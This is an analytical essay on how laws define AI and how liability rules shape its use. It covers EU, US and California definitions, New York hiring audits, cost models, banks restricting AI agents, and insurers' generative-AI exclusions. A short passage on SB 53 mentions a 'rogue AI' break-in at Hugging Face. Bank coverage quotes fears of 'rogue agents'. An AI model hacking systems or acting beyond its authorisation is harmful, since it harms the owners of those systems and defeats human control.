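Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may keep learning after release but doesn't have to. The autonomy requirement excludes very little, because under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program meets it by producing a result on its own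 from figures that a person typed in. Whether a program counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers" how to generate its outputs.

The AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate bill that would declare AI systems to be products, covers software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. The software must do this with machine learning, with a model based on statistics or symbolic rules, or with any other "algorithmic or computational" method, even one that never changes. That last category is so broad that the requirement probably excludes no software.

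A fixed dosing formula is AI under the American definition and generally not under the European one. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons", and a programmer wrote every step of the formula. The boundary becomes less clear as the programmer adds rules. In its guidelines, the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they reason from encoded knowledge, even though human experts supplied their rules. It later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different. A program that chains 400 rules about drug interactions and blood results could plausibly be classified either way.

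Logistic regression is even harder to classify. This decades-old statistical method adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a developer uses the records of 50,000 patients to find the weights for age, body weight, kidney function and dose, and the program then picks the largest dose with less than a 1% chance of serious bleeding. The weights come from the data, as they do in any learned model.

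The Commission nonetheless lists logistic regression among the methods outside the definition, and did so on request, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*. It reasons that such methods can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", which it defines elsewhere as following human-programmed rules with no learning at any stage. The dosing regression doesn't fit that description. The exclusion also appears in a passage about improving mathematical optimisation, so a patient's lawyer could argue that it covers only regressions that speed up some other calculation. The guidelines also treat software trained on labelled examples as AI, and a record of which patients bled is a set of labelled examples.

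A language model is AI under both definitions, and the Commission gives language models as an example. Other learned models could still fall under a further exclusion, which covers any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning. A developer could therefore argue in court that its neural network is not AI because it does no better than an average, though that could be awkward to admit to customers.

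Adding California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, gives this comparison:

| Dosing program | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | AI LEAD Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Not AI | AI | Not covered |
| Logistic regression | Probably not AI | AI | Not covered |
| Language model | AI | AI | Covered only above 10^26 training operations |

In Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025), lawyers found no obvious logic behind which examples fall inside the definition of an AI system and which fall outside it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made a similar complaint in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

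The vague definition causes fewer problems in the AI Act than it would in a liability statute. The European Commission points out that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition have no duties under the Act, because further tests for prohibited, high-risk and other listed uses decide what a developer must do. A statute that made deployers strictly liable for harm from any "AI system" within Article 3(1) would adopt the vague definition without those tests. The patient harmed by the language model would collect $200,000, while the one harmed by the regression would have to litigate a question about mathematical optimisation.

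### Whether any definition can last

Better drafting may not solve the problem. Casey and Lemley (2020) argue in *You Might Be a Robot* that even experts have no decent definition of robots or AI, and that technical progress keeps making it harder to tell people from robots and robots from "dumb" machines. Lawmakers write definitions for one purpose that end up covering things they didn't intend. For example, Casey and Lemley consider the wording of a California law on social media bots broad enough to cover people who post from a smartphone. They also cite federal vehicle standards that assumed a human driver and so risked excluding cars that drive better than humans.

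Casey and Lemley mainly advise regulating conduct instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns". For the hospital, that would mean a rule about wrong doses that applies equally to people and machines. Where the law must separate robots from everything else, they want courts to decide case by case, using six functional criteria, because they think judges are better placed than legislators. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and it to be short-lived.

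One decent reply is that a statute needs only a definition that works for its own purpose, which is much easier to write than a correct account of what AI is. For decades, lawmakers have written rules that apply to licensed reactors and listed vaccines. They could likewise list approved dosing programs without settling whether logistic regression is intelligent.

Case-by-case decisions also come too late for some of the people who need them. Before a dosing program injures anyone, an insurer has to price the risk that it will, and a hospital choosing between two programs has to compare their risks.

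 This objection carries less weight in tort than in licensing, because developers already have to guess what a court will call reasonable care.

Casey and Lemley accept, as a fallback, a definition that someone keeps up to date, and others support this idea too. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado applies it to the most capable models and warns that an overly broad definition burdens relatively benign ones. Updating works only if someone has the power and the information to do it.

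### Hiring software in New York

The best evidence on how companies respond to a legal definition comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains.

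New York City's Local Law 144 defines an automated employment decision tool by both technique and use. It covers any computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The list of techniques is very broad, but the city's rules limit which uses count. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not apply to an employer that gives the score 30% of the weight and two interviews 35% each.

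In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. They found that 18 (about 5%) had posted audits and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices. As the study's title suggests, the other employers may not have broken the law. An employer with no audit may not use an automated hiring tool, or may use one but leave the final decision to a recruiter. Outsiders can't tell which. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

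Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair. But employers with worse results also had an incentive to decide that the law did not apply to them or to stop using the tool, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

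A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that non-compliance explains some of the low numbers. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Weak enforcement therefore probably contributed to the low numbers, along with the generous definition, because a company that expects nobody to check has little need to redesign its hiring process.

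### An exemption that developers grant themselves

The EU's AI Act also lets developers judge whether their own systems are high-risk. AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, normally are. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does only something limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for a human assessment, or improving work that a person has already finished.

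The developer makes this assessment, documents it before selling the system and shows it to regulators on request. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Software that converts CVs into a common format probably qualifies, but software that ranks applicants does not. A program that sets aside "incomplete" applications falls in between. Its developer could call this a clerical task, even though applicants are effectively rejected if nobody reads their applications.

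A regulator can overrule the developer, and can fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. There is no useful data yet on how often developers claim the exemption, because the duties it would spare them do not start until December 2027. The Article 6(3) exemption is not available for dosing software that needs outside approval as a medical device, because that software is high-risk under product safety law rather than the annex.

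Under the AI Liability Directive, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence only for high-risk systems, so a developer's classification of its own product might have affected what evidence a victim could get. The victim could have challenged the classification, but would have had to do so before getting the documents that showed it was wrong.

### A line drawn in training compute

SB 53 regulates "frontier developers", which according to the National Law Review are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

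Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that the law would reach more companies over time, because cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over its threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic seemed to expect its own models to cross the threshold too. In a 2025 note reproduced by Willison, the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

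According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), which SB 53 also counts.

The law can still cover Anthropic, because a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that the company's strongest models are above it. But the duty to publish a report on each frontier model does not apply to models below the threshold, however capable they are.

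Suppose a model with a given skill at hacking takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train this year, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, an equally dangerous model takes 0.5 × 10^26 operations, and the definition no longer covers it. This can happen without any developer trying to evade the law. Developers save compute because it is expensive, and nothing suggests that Anthropic trained smaller models to avoid SB 53.

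A developer could deliberately game a compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it, or by training a small model on the answers of a huge one and counting only the small model's operations. A useful test for gaming is whether the company would have made the same choice if the definition had not existed. Courts and regulators can respond to gaming by looking at the substance of what the company did. If technical progress has made the definition outdated, there is no evasion to punish, and the threshold itself has to change.

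California has been reluctant to delegate the power to update its AI thresholds. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset parts of its threshold by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, but the California State Assembly reports that legislators removed it in response to opposition. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, annually from January 2027.

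The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A training compute threshold is simple and predictable for developers, but hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders can more easily check what a model can do, but only once it exists.

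Alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. A Michigan bill sets thresholds of $100 million for a company's spending over the previous year and $5 million for spending on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Accountants can verify spending, but the amount needed to train an equally capable model falls over time, as does the compute. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for voluntary limits. A legal threshold based on pretraining loss would miss skills that a model acquires later through reinforcement learning.

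The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. This flexibility makes the definition somewhat less predictable but much less likely to become outdated.

Compute is also only one of SB 53's filters. California officials said July's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold depends on the harm as well as the model, so the episode is not clear evidence against the compute line. In November the state recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards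 would make the compute line less important, although the state would still have to define an AI company.

### When an injured person disputes the definition

All of this evidence concerns duties to regulators, such as audits, notices and reports. There seems to be no comparable evidence of companies redesigning or relabelling software to avoid paying victims. Liability differs from these duties in ways that could make such avoidance either more or less likely.

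A company's own classification protects it much less in a lawsuit. A New York employer can decide that Local Law 144 does not cover it and may never be challenged, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $500. A developer that decides its dosing program is not AI has to defend that view against a patient with $200,000 at stake, an expert witness and, usually, a right to demand documents. Judges are also used to ignoring labels. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that FedEx's delivery drivers in California were employees even though their contracts called them independent contractors. That case was about pay and expenses, but companies use the same label to avoid vicarious liability.

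On the other hand, a company that would not rebuild its software to save the cost of an audit might do so to avoid the larger cost of strict liability in 300 hospitals. A vague definition helps defendants even when nobody has gamed it. If the patient in the regression example has a 60% chance of persuading a court that the program is AI, the expected award falls from $200,000 to $120,000 before legal costs, and the developer can offer a correspondingly lower settlement.

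Companies can also game a definition to get inside it. They will want to do so where a statute protects AI developers from lawsuits, as the RISE Act would. The maker of a fixed-formula calculator could add a small learned component and call the whole product AI. If the protection covered only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, a developer just below that threshold would have a reason to train for longer.

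A very broad definition like the one in the AI LEAD Act removes most of the incentive to switch techniques to avoid the rule. But the rule is then no longer really about AI, because it also covers software as simple as a spreadsheet. Anyone who supports it because learned models are uniquely opaque has to explain why it should apply to software that isn't opaque.

### Disputed boundaries in neutral law

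Technology-neutral law leads to these arguments too, because it has its own categories. American courts disagreed about whether a hospital that gave a patient infected blood had supplied a product or a service. The patient's claim depended on the answer, even though nobody had changed the blood to fit a definition. In 1954 New York's highest court held that it was a service, so the patient could not rely on sales law. In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court treated blood as a product and allowed strict liability. Legislatures across the country then passed statutes protecting hospitals and blood banks.

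Dosing software raises the same dispute. A developer could sell the hospital a program, or have its own staff run the program remotely and send back a recommended dose for each patient. The second arrangement looks more like a service, so a developer worried about product liability might choose it. The EU's directive limits this tactic by treating software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, but it does not cover services as such. If a pharmacist employed by the developer reviews each dose before sending it, the patient may have to argue over whether the software or the pharmacist's advice caused the harm.

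The boundary around AI is probably less stable than the one around products, because AI techniques change faster and developers can design their systems to fall on either side of it. But an AI-specific statute can also settle an older dispute. The AI LEAD Act would declare AI systems to be products, so the parties would no longer argue over whether a system is a product or a service. They would argue over whether it counts as AI, and the patient would nearly always win that argument under the Act's definition.

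## How unequal liability moves work between people, programs and places

A company can reduce its exposure to an AI-specific liability rule without disputing the definition of AI. It can give the work to a person or a fixed program, move somewhere with lighter law, pass the loss on by contract, or place the risk in a firm with too few assets to pay damages. Companies have been observed doing some of these things. In other cases, the link to liability is inferred, or the result appears only in an economic model.

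### One task, three ways of doing it

Suppose a person, a fixed program and an AI system can all do a task equally well. The table shows the cost per task, including residual harm, for each of them and for a second, more harmful AI system.

| Who does the task | Cost to a careful firm | Residual harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost if only AI carries strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
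| Person | $10.00 | $2.00 | $12.00 | $10.00 |
| Fixed program | $9.80 | $1.50 | $11.30 | $9.80 |
| AI | $9.50 | $1.00 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| More harmful AI | $9.50 | $4.00 | $13.50 | $13.50 |

If the firm is strictly liable for the first AI system but liable only in negligence for the person and the program, it faces costs of $10 for the person, $9.80 for the program and $10.50 for the AI, so it picks the program. The total cost to society is then $11.30, when the AI could have done the work for $10.50. The firm even prefers the person to the AI, although the person is the most expensive choice once the victims' losses are counted.

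Strict liability for all three corrects this, because the firm then bears the total cost of each option and chooses the AI. Negligence for all three also leads it to choose the AI, at $9.50, but only by luck, since the firm ignores residual harm. If the only AI available is the more harmful one, the firm still chooses it at $9.50, and the total cost to society is $2.20 higher than with the program. In that case, strict liability for AI alone works better than negligence for all three, because it raises the AI's cost to the firm to $13.50 and the firm correctly chooses the program.

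With these costs, using the AI is best for society as long as its residual harm is below $1.80 per task. Under negligence for all, the firm uses the AI however harmful it is. Under AI-only strict liability, it uses the AI only if the residual harm is below 30 cents. The unequal rule therefore keeps out useful systems whose residual harm is between 30 cents and $1.80, while neutral negligence lets in systems whose harm exceeds $1.80. A lawmaker choosing between these two rules needs an estimate of the AI's residual harm, which the principle of neutrality doesn't provide.

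Lawmakers could avoid the problem by imposing strict liability on everyone, as Germany does for vehicle keepers, but few people in the AI debate want strict liability for pharmacists.

The example assumes that the firm takes reasonable care under every rule and can always pay, that every victim with a valid claim recovers exactly what they lost, and that lawsuits cost nothing. It also assumes that the victims are strangers who can do nothing about the risk.

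### Care and activity

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He separated the care people take each time they do something from how often they do it, which economists call the activity level. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a driver watched the road, but seldom whether the trip was worth making. A careful driver does not pay for the accidents that happen despite that care, and so may drive too much. Under strict liability, the driver pays for those accidents too, and so has to weigh them when deciding how much to drive.

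A court can examine how carefully a firm ran its AI, but will not usually ask whether the firm should have used a fixed program instead, just as it will not usually ask whether a driver should have made an extra trip. Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent is an exception, but it is easier to apply to an extremely dangerous model than to one that costs society a few dollars more per task.

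Neutral negligence can also lead to overuse of the right technology. Suppose the firm uses the safer AI and charges customers its own cost of $9.50. A customer who values the task at $10 will buy it, even though the task costs society $10.50. Strict liability would raise the price to $10.50, so that customer would not buy it.

Shavell's conclusion depends on who the victims are. If they are customers who understand the risk, they will pay $1 less for a service that exposes them to $1 of expected harm, so the firm takes the harm into account even under negligence. If the victims are strangers who could reduce accidents by changing how much of an activity they do, strict liability gives them little reason to change, and none of the usual rules gives both sides the right incentives. Li and colleagues cite work showing that splitting the residual harm between the two sides does not solve this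 problem.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell criticised the rule that limits strict liability to unusual dangers such as blasting. Common activities can cause as much harm despite reasonable care, so the argument about activity levels for strict liability also applies to them. This counts against an AI-only rule whose main justification is that AI is new.

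Economists have since adapted these models to machines. Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) assumes that every vehicle on the road is autonomous, so drivers' care no longer matters. Ordinary strict liability works badly when two such cars collide, because each owner both pays and receives compensation. Shavell proposes that owners pay damages to the state instead, so that each bears the full cost of the collision. The proposal does not apply directly to today's roads, where most cars still have human drivers.

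Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), in *Liability for Robots II*, assume that operators and victims can take precautions and that manufacturers can invest in safer designs. They would make careless operators and victims pay for their own negligence, and manufacturers pay for the remaining accidents. Manufacturers of unsafe robots would then have to charge more and would lose customers. But if the law applied this rule to the AI and left the fixed program under negligence, the firm in the example would still pick the program. Li and colleagues instead assume that AI systems will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so the care people take still matters.

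All of this comes from models. Nobody seems to have measured whether firms switch from AI to a fixed program because only the AI carries strict liability, and few AI-only strict liability rules are in force to study. The nearest figure is from a survey cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). About 60% of business leaders in it said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. Errors cost a firm money even when it owes no damages, so the survey is weak evidence about liability in particular.

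### Why moving the company seldom moves the law

A developer can rarely escape a strict rule on physical injuries by moving its headquarters, because courts usually begin with the law of the place where the injury happened. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs generally governs torts, regardless of where the defendant acted. If a developer in Texas supplies a dosing program that injures a patient in Hamburg, moving to Singapore will not free it from German law.

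Rome II has a more detailed rule for defective products. If the patient and the developer live in different countries, a court first looks to the law of the country where the patient lives, then to that of the country where the buyer acquired the product, and then to that of the country where the injury occurred. It applies the first of these laws whose country is one where the product was marketed. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in that country can rely on its home law, but a company that licenses software to German hospitals cannot plausibly claim that sales in Germany were unforeseeable.

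Each American state has its own rules for deciding which law applies to a dispute. In personal injury cases, many courts start with the law of the state where the injury occurred and depart from it if another state has a closer connection to the dispute. This approach is meant to help states protect their residents, because a state's own rules would achieve little if every supplier could rely on a weaker law from elsewhere.

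Relocation can still affect a company's liability under these rules. A developer can avoid claims in a strict country by withdrawing its product, but it then loses its customers there. When a company whose machines work locally, such as a robotaxi operator, moves its operations, its accidents happen in the new place and that place's law applies. Uber's move to Arizona was of this type, but its aim was to avoid a permit rule, not liability. It can also be hard to say where a purely financial loss occurred when the customer, the bank and the server are in different countries.

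A favourable law also does little for a patient who cannot bring the developer to court. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey had badly injured a hand in a metal-shearing machine from an English manufacturer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the claim, because the manufacturer had not directed its business at that state. A patient who wins against a company with no local assets may still have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

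Doctors provide some evidence on whether liability affects where people work, because a doctor who moves to another state treats patients there and comes under its malpractice law. Kessler, Sage and Becker (2005), in *Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services*, estimated that the number of doctors grew about 3% more in states that adopted certain limits on malpractice claims. But Hyman and colleagues (2015), in *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?*, found no evidence that Texas's 2003 reforms had increased the number of doctors there. If liability has at most a small effect on where doctors work, it should have an even smaller effect on where software developers work, since developers mostly do not change the applicable law by moving. This is an inference, because neither study looked at AI.

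### Passing the loss on by contract

Whether a contract that shifts a loss changes who does the work depends on who ends up bearing the loss. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for the AI's $1 of residual harm. The developer adds $1 to its price, and the firm still faces a total cost of $10.50. If the firm agrees to cover the developer's losses instead, the price falls by $1 but the firm pays the victims itself, so the total is the same. The firm's choice changes only if the contract leaves the loss with customers who don't understand the risk, because they won't demand a discount and the AI will cost the firm $9.50 again.

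American banks have recently used their contracts in this way. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking other companies' AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan also warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear the losses.

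Other banks soon followed. Under Citi's revised user agreement, customers are responsible for what third-party agents do on their behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026) reports that PNC and Citizens also changed their terms. These terms are private rules with AI-specific wording, since they name AI agents.

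The shift of losses from banks to customers who use AI agents may be less new than it looks. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) traces it to how Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments, treats shared passwords. The regulation normally limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card or password within two business days. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that that person no longer had permission.

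If a customer gives a cousin a banking password to pay $900 in rent and the cousin sends $9,000 by mistake, the customer bears the loss. If an AI agent makes the same mistake with the same password, the bank will argue for the same result. The customer could reply that the exception that puts the loss on customers covers only a "person", which the regulation defines as a human or an organisation, and that software is neither. The bank would answer that the company running the agent is an organisation. If courts accept that, the banks' new terms mostly repeat the ordinary rule. If they don't, the terms may not help the banks, because federal law does not let consumers sign away their rights under these rules.

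The banks have also kept some work with people. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. The bank also said a human should approve money leaving an account. This is the most direct evidence that uncertainty about liability can keep a task with a human, because both the restriction and the bank's stated reason for it are on record.

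But the banks also have a commercial motive. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that JPMorgan is building its own tool for sweeping customers' cash. Blocking other companies' agents protects a bank's cheap deposits whatever the liability law is, so we can only infer how much of the decision comes from liability. Bank of America is writing liability rules with the companies that develop agents. If it still blocks those companies' agents after the rules are settled, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

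A hospital and an AI developer can agree by contract on who pays whom, but that agreement doesn't stop a patient who never signed it from suing. Under the EU's product liability directive, even a patient who had signed a waiver could sue the manufacturer. But the directive doesn't cover a European bank customer whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account, because that loss is purely financial.

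### Firms with too little to lose

Strict liability corrects the firm's choice only if the firm can pay. In a variant of the example with the more harmful AI, all three ways of doing the task carry strict liability. The AI's $4 of residual harm comes from a one-in-a-million chance of a $4 million injury, and the program's $1.50 comes from a one-in-100,000 chance of a $150,000 injury. The firm sets up a subsidiary with $250,000 in assets to do the work.

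The subsidiary can pay for one of the program's accidents in full, so the program still costs $11.30 per task. But it can lose no more than $250,000 in an AI accident, which cuts the AI's expected liability from $4 per task to 25 cents. The AI is now the cheapest option at $9.75, even though it is the worst choice for society at $13.50. A perfectly neutral rule therefore favours whichever technology has rare and very large accidents. Economists call a defendant that cannot pay for all the harm it causes judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan's developer, which could cause far more damage than it could pay for, has the same incentive without setting up a subsidiary.

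Businesses outside AI have put risky work into small, separate companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued the owner of ten companies, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that splitting a fleet this way was not enough by itself to make the owner personally liable. Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) estimates that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, mainly in hazardous industries. The estimate is based on counts of firms, so the motive is inferred, but it fits the pattern well.

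Nobody seems to have documented an AI company splitting itself up to avoid paying victims. This would be harder for a frontier developer, which needs a great deal of money and cannot easily appear poor, than for a small firm that rents a large developer's model and sells dosing advice to hospitals. The small firm may own very little. A hospital that replaces its pharmacist with such a firm exchanges an employee, for whose carelessness the hospital is liable, for a company that may be unable to pay damages.

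Lawmakers can respond by requiring insurance, as California does for autonomous vehicles, or by making another party pay if the first one does not, as the AI LEAD Act would do with deployers. Either remedy works without a definition of AI if it applies to everyone who does the dangerous task. But compulsory insurance depends on insurers being willing to sell it.

### The insurers' own rule

Insurers have begun to treat AI separately even where the law does not. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The clauses come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for much of the industry. The broadest clause, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes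 defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for injuries caused by products and finished work.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI as a learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A fixed formula should fall outside this definition because it isn't trained on data. A logistic regression is harder to classify, because it learns from data and a court could call the figure it produces a response. The definition therefore leads to the same disputes as a statutory one.

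Suppose a builder miscalculates the load on a balcony by hand, and the balcony collapses and injures a guest, who loses $200,000. The builder is negligent and the insurer pays. If the builder had carelessly accepted the same wrong answer from a language model, neutral negligence law would give the guest the same claim, but the insurer could refuse to pay under the CG 40 47 exclusion. A small building firm might not have $200,000 to pay the guest itself. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the exclusion depends on a connection between the AI and the claim, so using AI for a single estimate could be enough to trigger it.

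W. R. Berkley, another insurer, has a much wider exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could apply to a builder who never used AI but bought a beam from a supplier who did. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) checked exclusions against a catalogue of AI threats and found that Berkley's wording excludes 39 of them, compared with three for Verisk's on a cautious reading.

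In the three-way example, the AI is only 30 cents cheaper per task than the program under neutral negligence. Even a careful firm wants insurance, because courts make mistakes and defending a lawsuit is expensive. If ordinary insurance covers the person and the program but the firm has to buy separate cover for AI at 40 cents per task, the AI costs $9.90 and the firm picks the program at $9.80. The firm moves away from the AI even though the law treats all three alike. This result is also modelled, so it isn't evidence of what insurers charge in practice.

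Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes also reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed either the ISO clauses or their own versions by April.

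Despite that title, these are records of filings with state regulators. A filing lets an insurer use a clause but does not show how many customers have it in their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the clauses, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI, which leaves insurer and customer to argue about cover after an accident.

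A business whose policy excludes AI losses may be able to find cover elsewhere. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber, technology errors and company directors' policies may still pay for some AI losses. Independent Agent describes a specialist policy from Testudo, sold through the Lloyd's market in London, that would cover bodily injury caused by reliance on AI output, though not for developers. Rosanes says that no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state) fills the gap. A small builder may therefore find the alternatives harder to buy.

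Specialist policies also suggest that insurers avoid AI partly by choice, not only because they can't insure it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* reaches that conclusion about many of the excluded threats. Some caution is still reasonable, because more than 80% of AI deployments rely on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, and one faulty update could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and would gain from a larger market, but the worry about simultaneous claims is sound, and it applies equally to a dosing program that 300 hospitals share.

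Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium, since a policy that excludes something nearly every business uses is hard to sell. Victims would be better off with this coverage than with an exclusion. It would also improve the firm's choice of technology if the premium reflected how much harm the particular system does. A flat surcharge on anything called AI would discourage firms from using the safer system in the table as strongly as the more harmful one.

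## What liability does to innovation

A hospital can choose only among the dosing programs that developers have built. Liability also influences which programs developers build, how safe they make them and when they release them. It has at least four effects on these decisions, and they do not all point the same way, though people on both sides of the AI debate tend to treat them as one effect with an obvious direction.

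The prospect of paying damages makes a risky product less profitable, so a developer may abandon it. It also makes a safer version more valuable, so the developer may spend more on research. If nobody knows how courts will rule, the developer may wait to see what happens to its competitors. Customers who expect compensation if a product harms them may be more willing to buy, which rewards developers for building new products.

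Whether a developer abandons a product or improves it depends mainly on how much the developer expects to pay in liability. Expecting to pay $2 million a year creates much the same incentives whether the rule covers only AI or all software. Singling out AI makes a difference when the developer could do the job another way. A rule that made learned models expensive and left fixed formulas alone would push research towards formulas, much as it changed the firm's choice in the cost model. How long developers delay depends on how clear the rule is, and an AI-specific rule could be clearer or vaguer than a neutral one. Customers' confidence depends on whether they expect to be treated worse when AI injures them than when something else does, and a neutral rule could fix that as well as an AI-specific one.

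Most of the research measures only what happens when liability rises or falls, and the best of it is about manufacturing and medicine, not AI.

### Liability costs and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) was the first large study. It compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s, measuring each firm's liability costs by what it paid for liability insurance. At the sample average, liability costs increased research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs and negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were worried about claims over defective designs.

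The study compares different firms and does not follow what happened when the law changed, so it can't rule out that inventive firms simply attract more lawsuits. In a later essay, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi notes that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, but accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. He is much more pessimistic about product liability in this essay than the 15% figure suggests, arguing that customers may value the extra safety at less than it costs, and that the unpredictability of the largest awards discourages new products altogether.

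An AI supplier's liability has to be compared with its revenue. If a dosing program injures 10 patients per million doses at $200,000 each, strict liability costs its developer $2 per dose. That is 10% of sales for a developer charging $20 a dose, and 80% for one charging $2.50. The second developer is much more likely to give up. But manufacturers' insurance costs from forty years ago can't establish a precise threshold for AI companies.

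### When the user is liable
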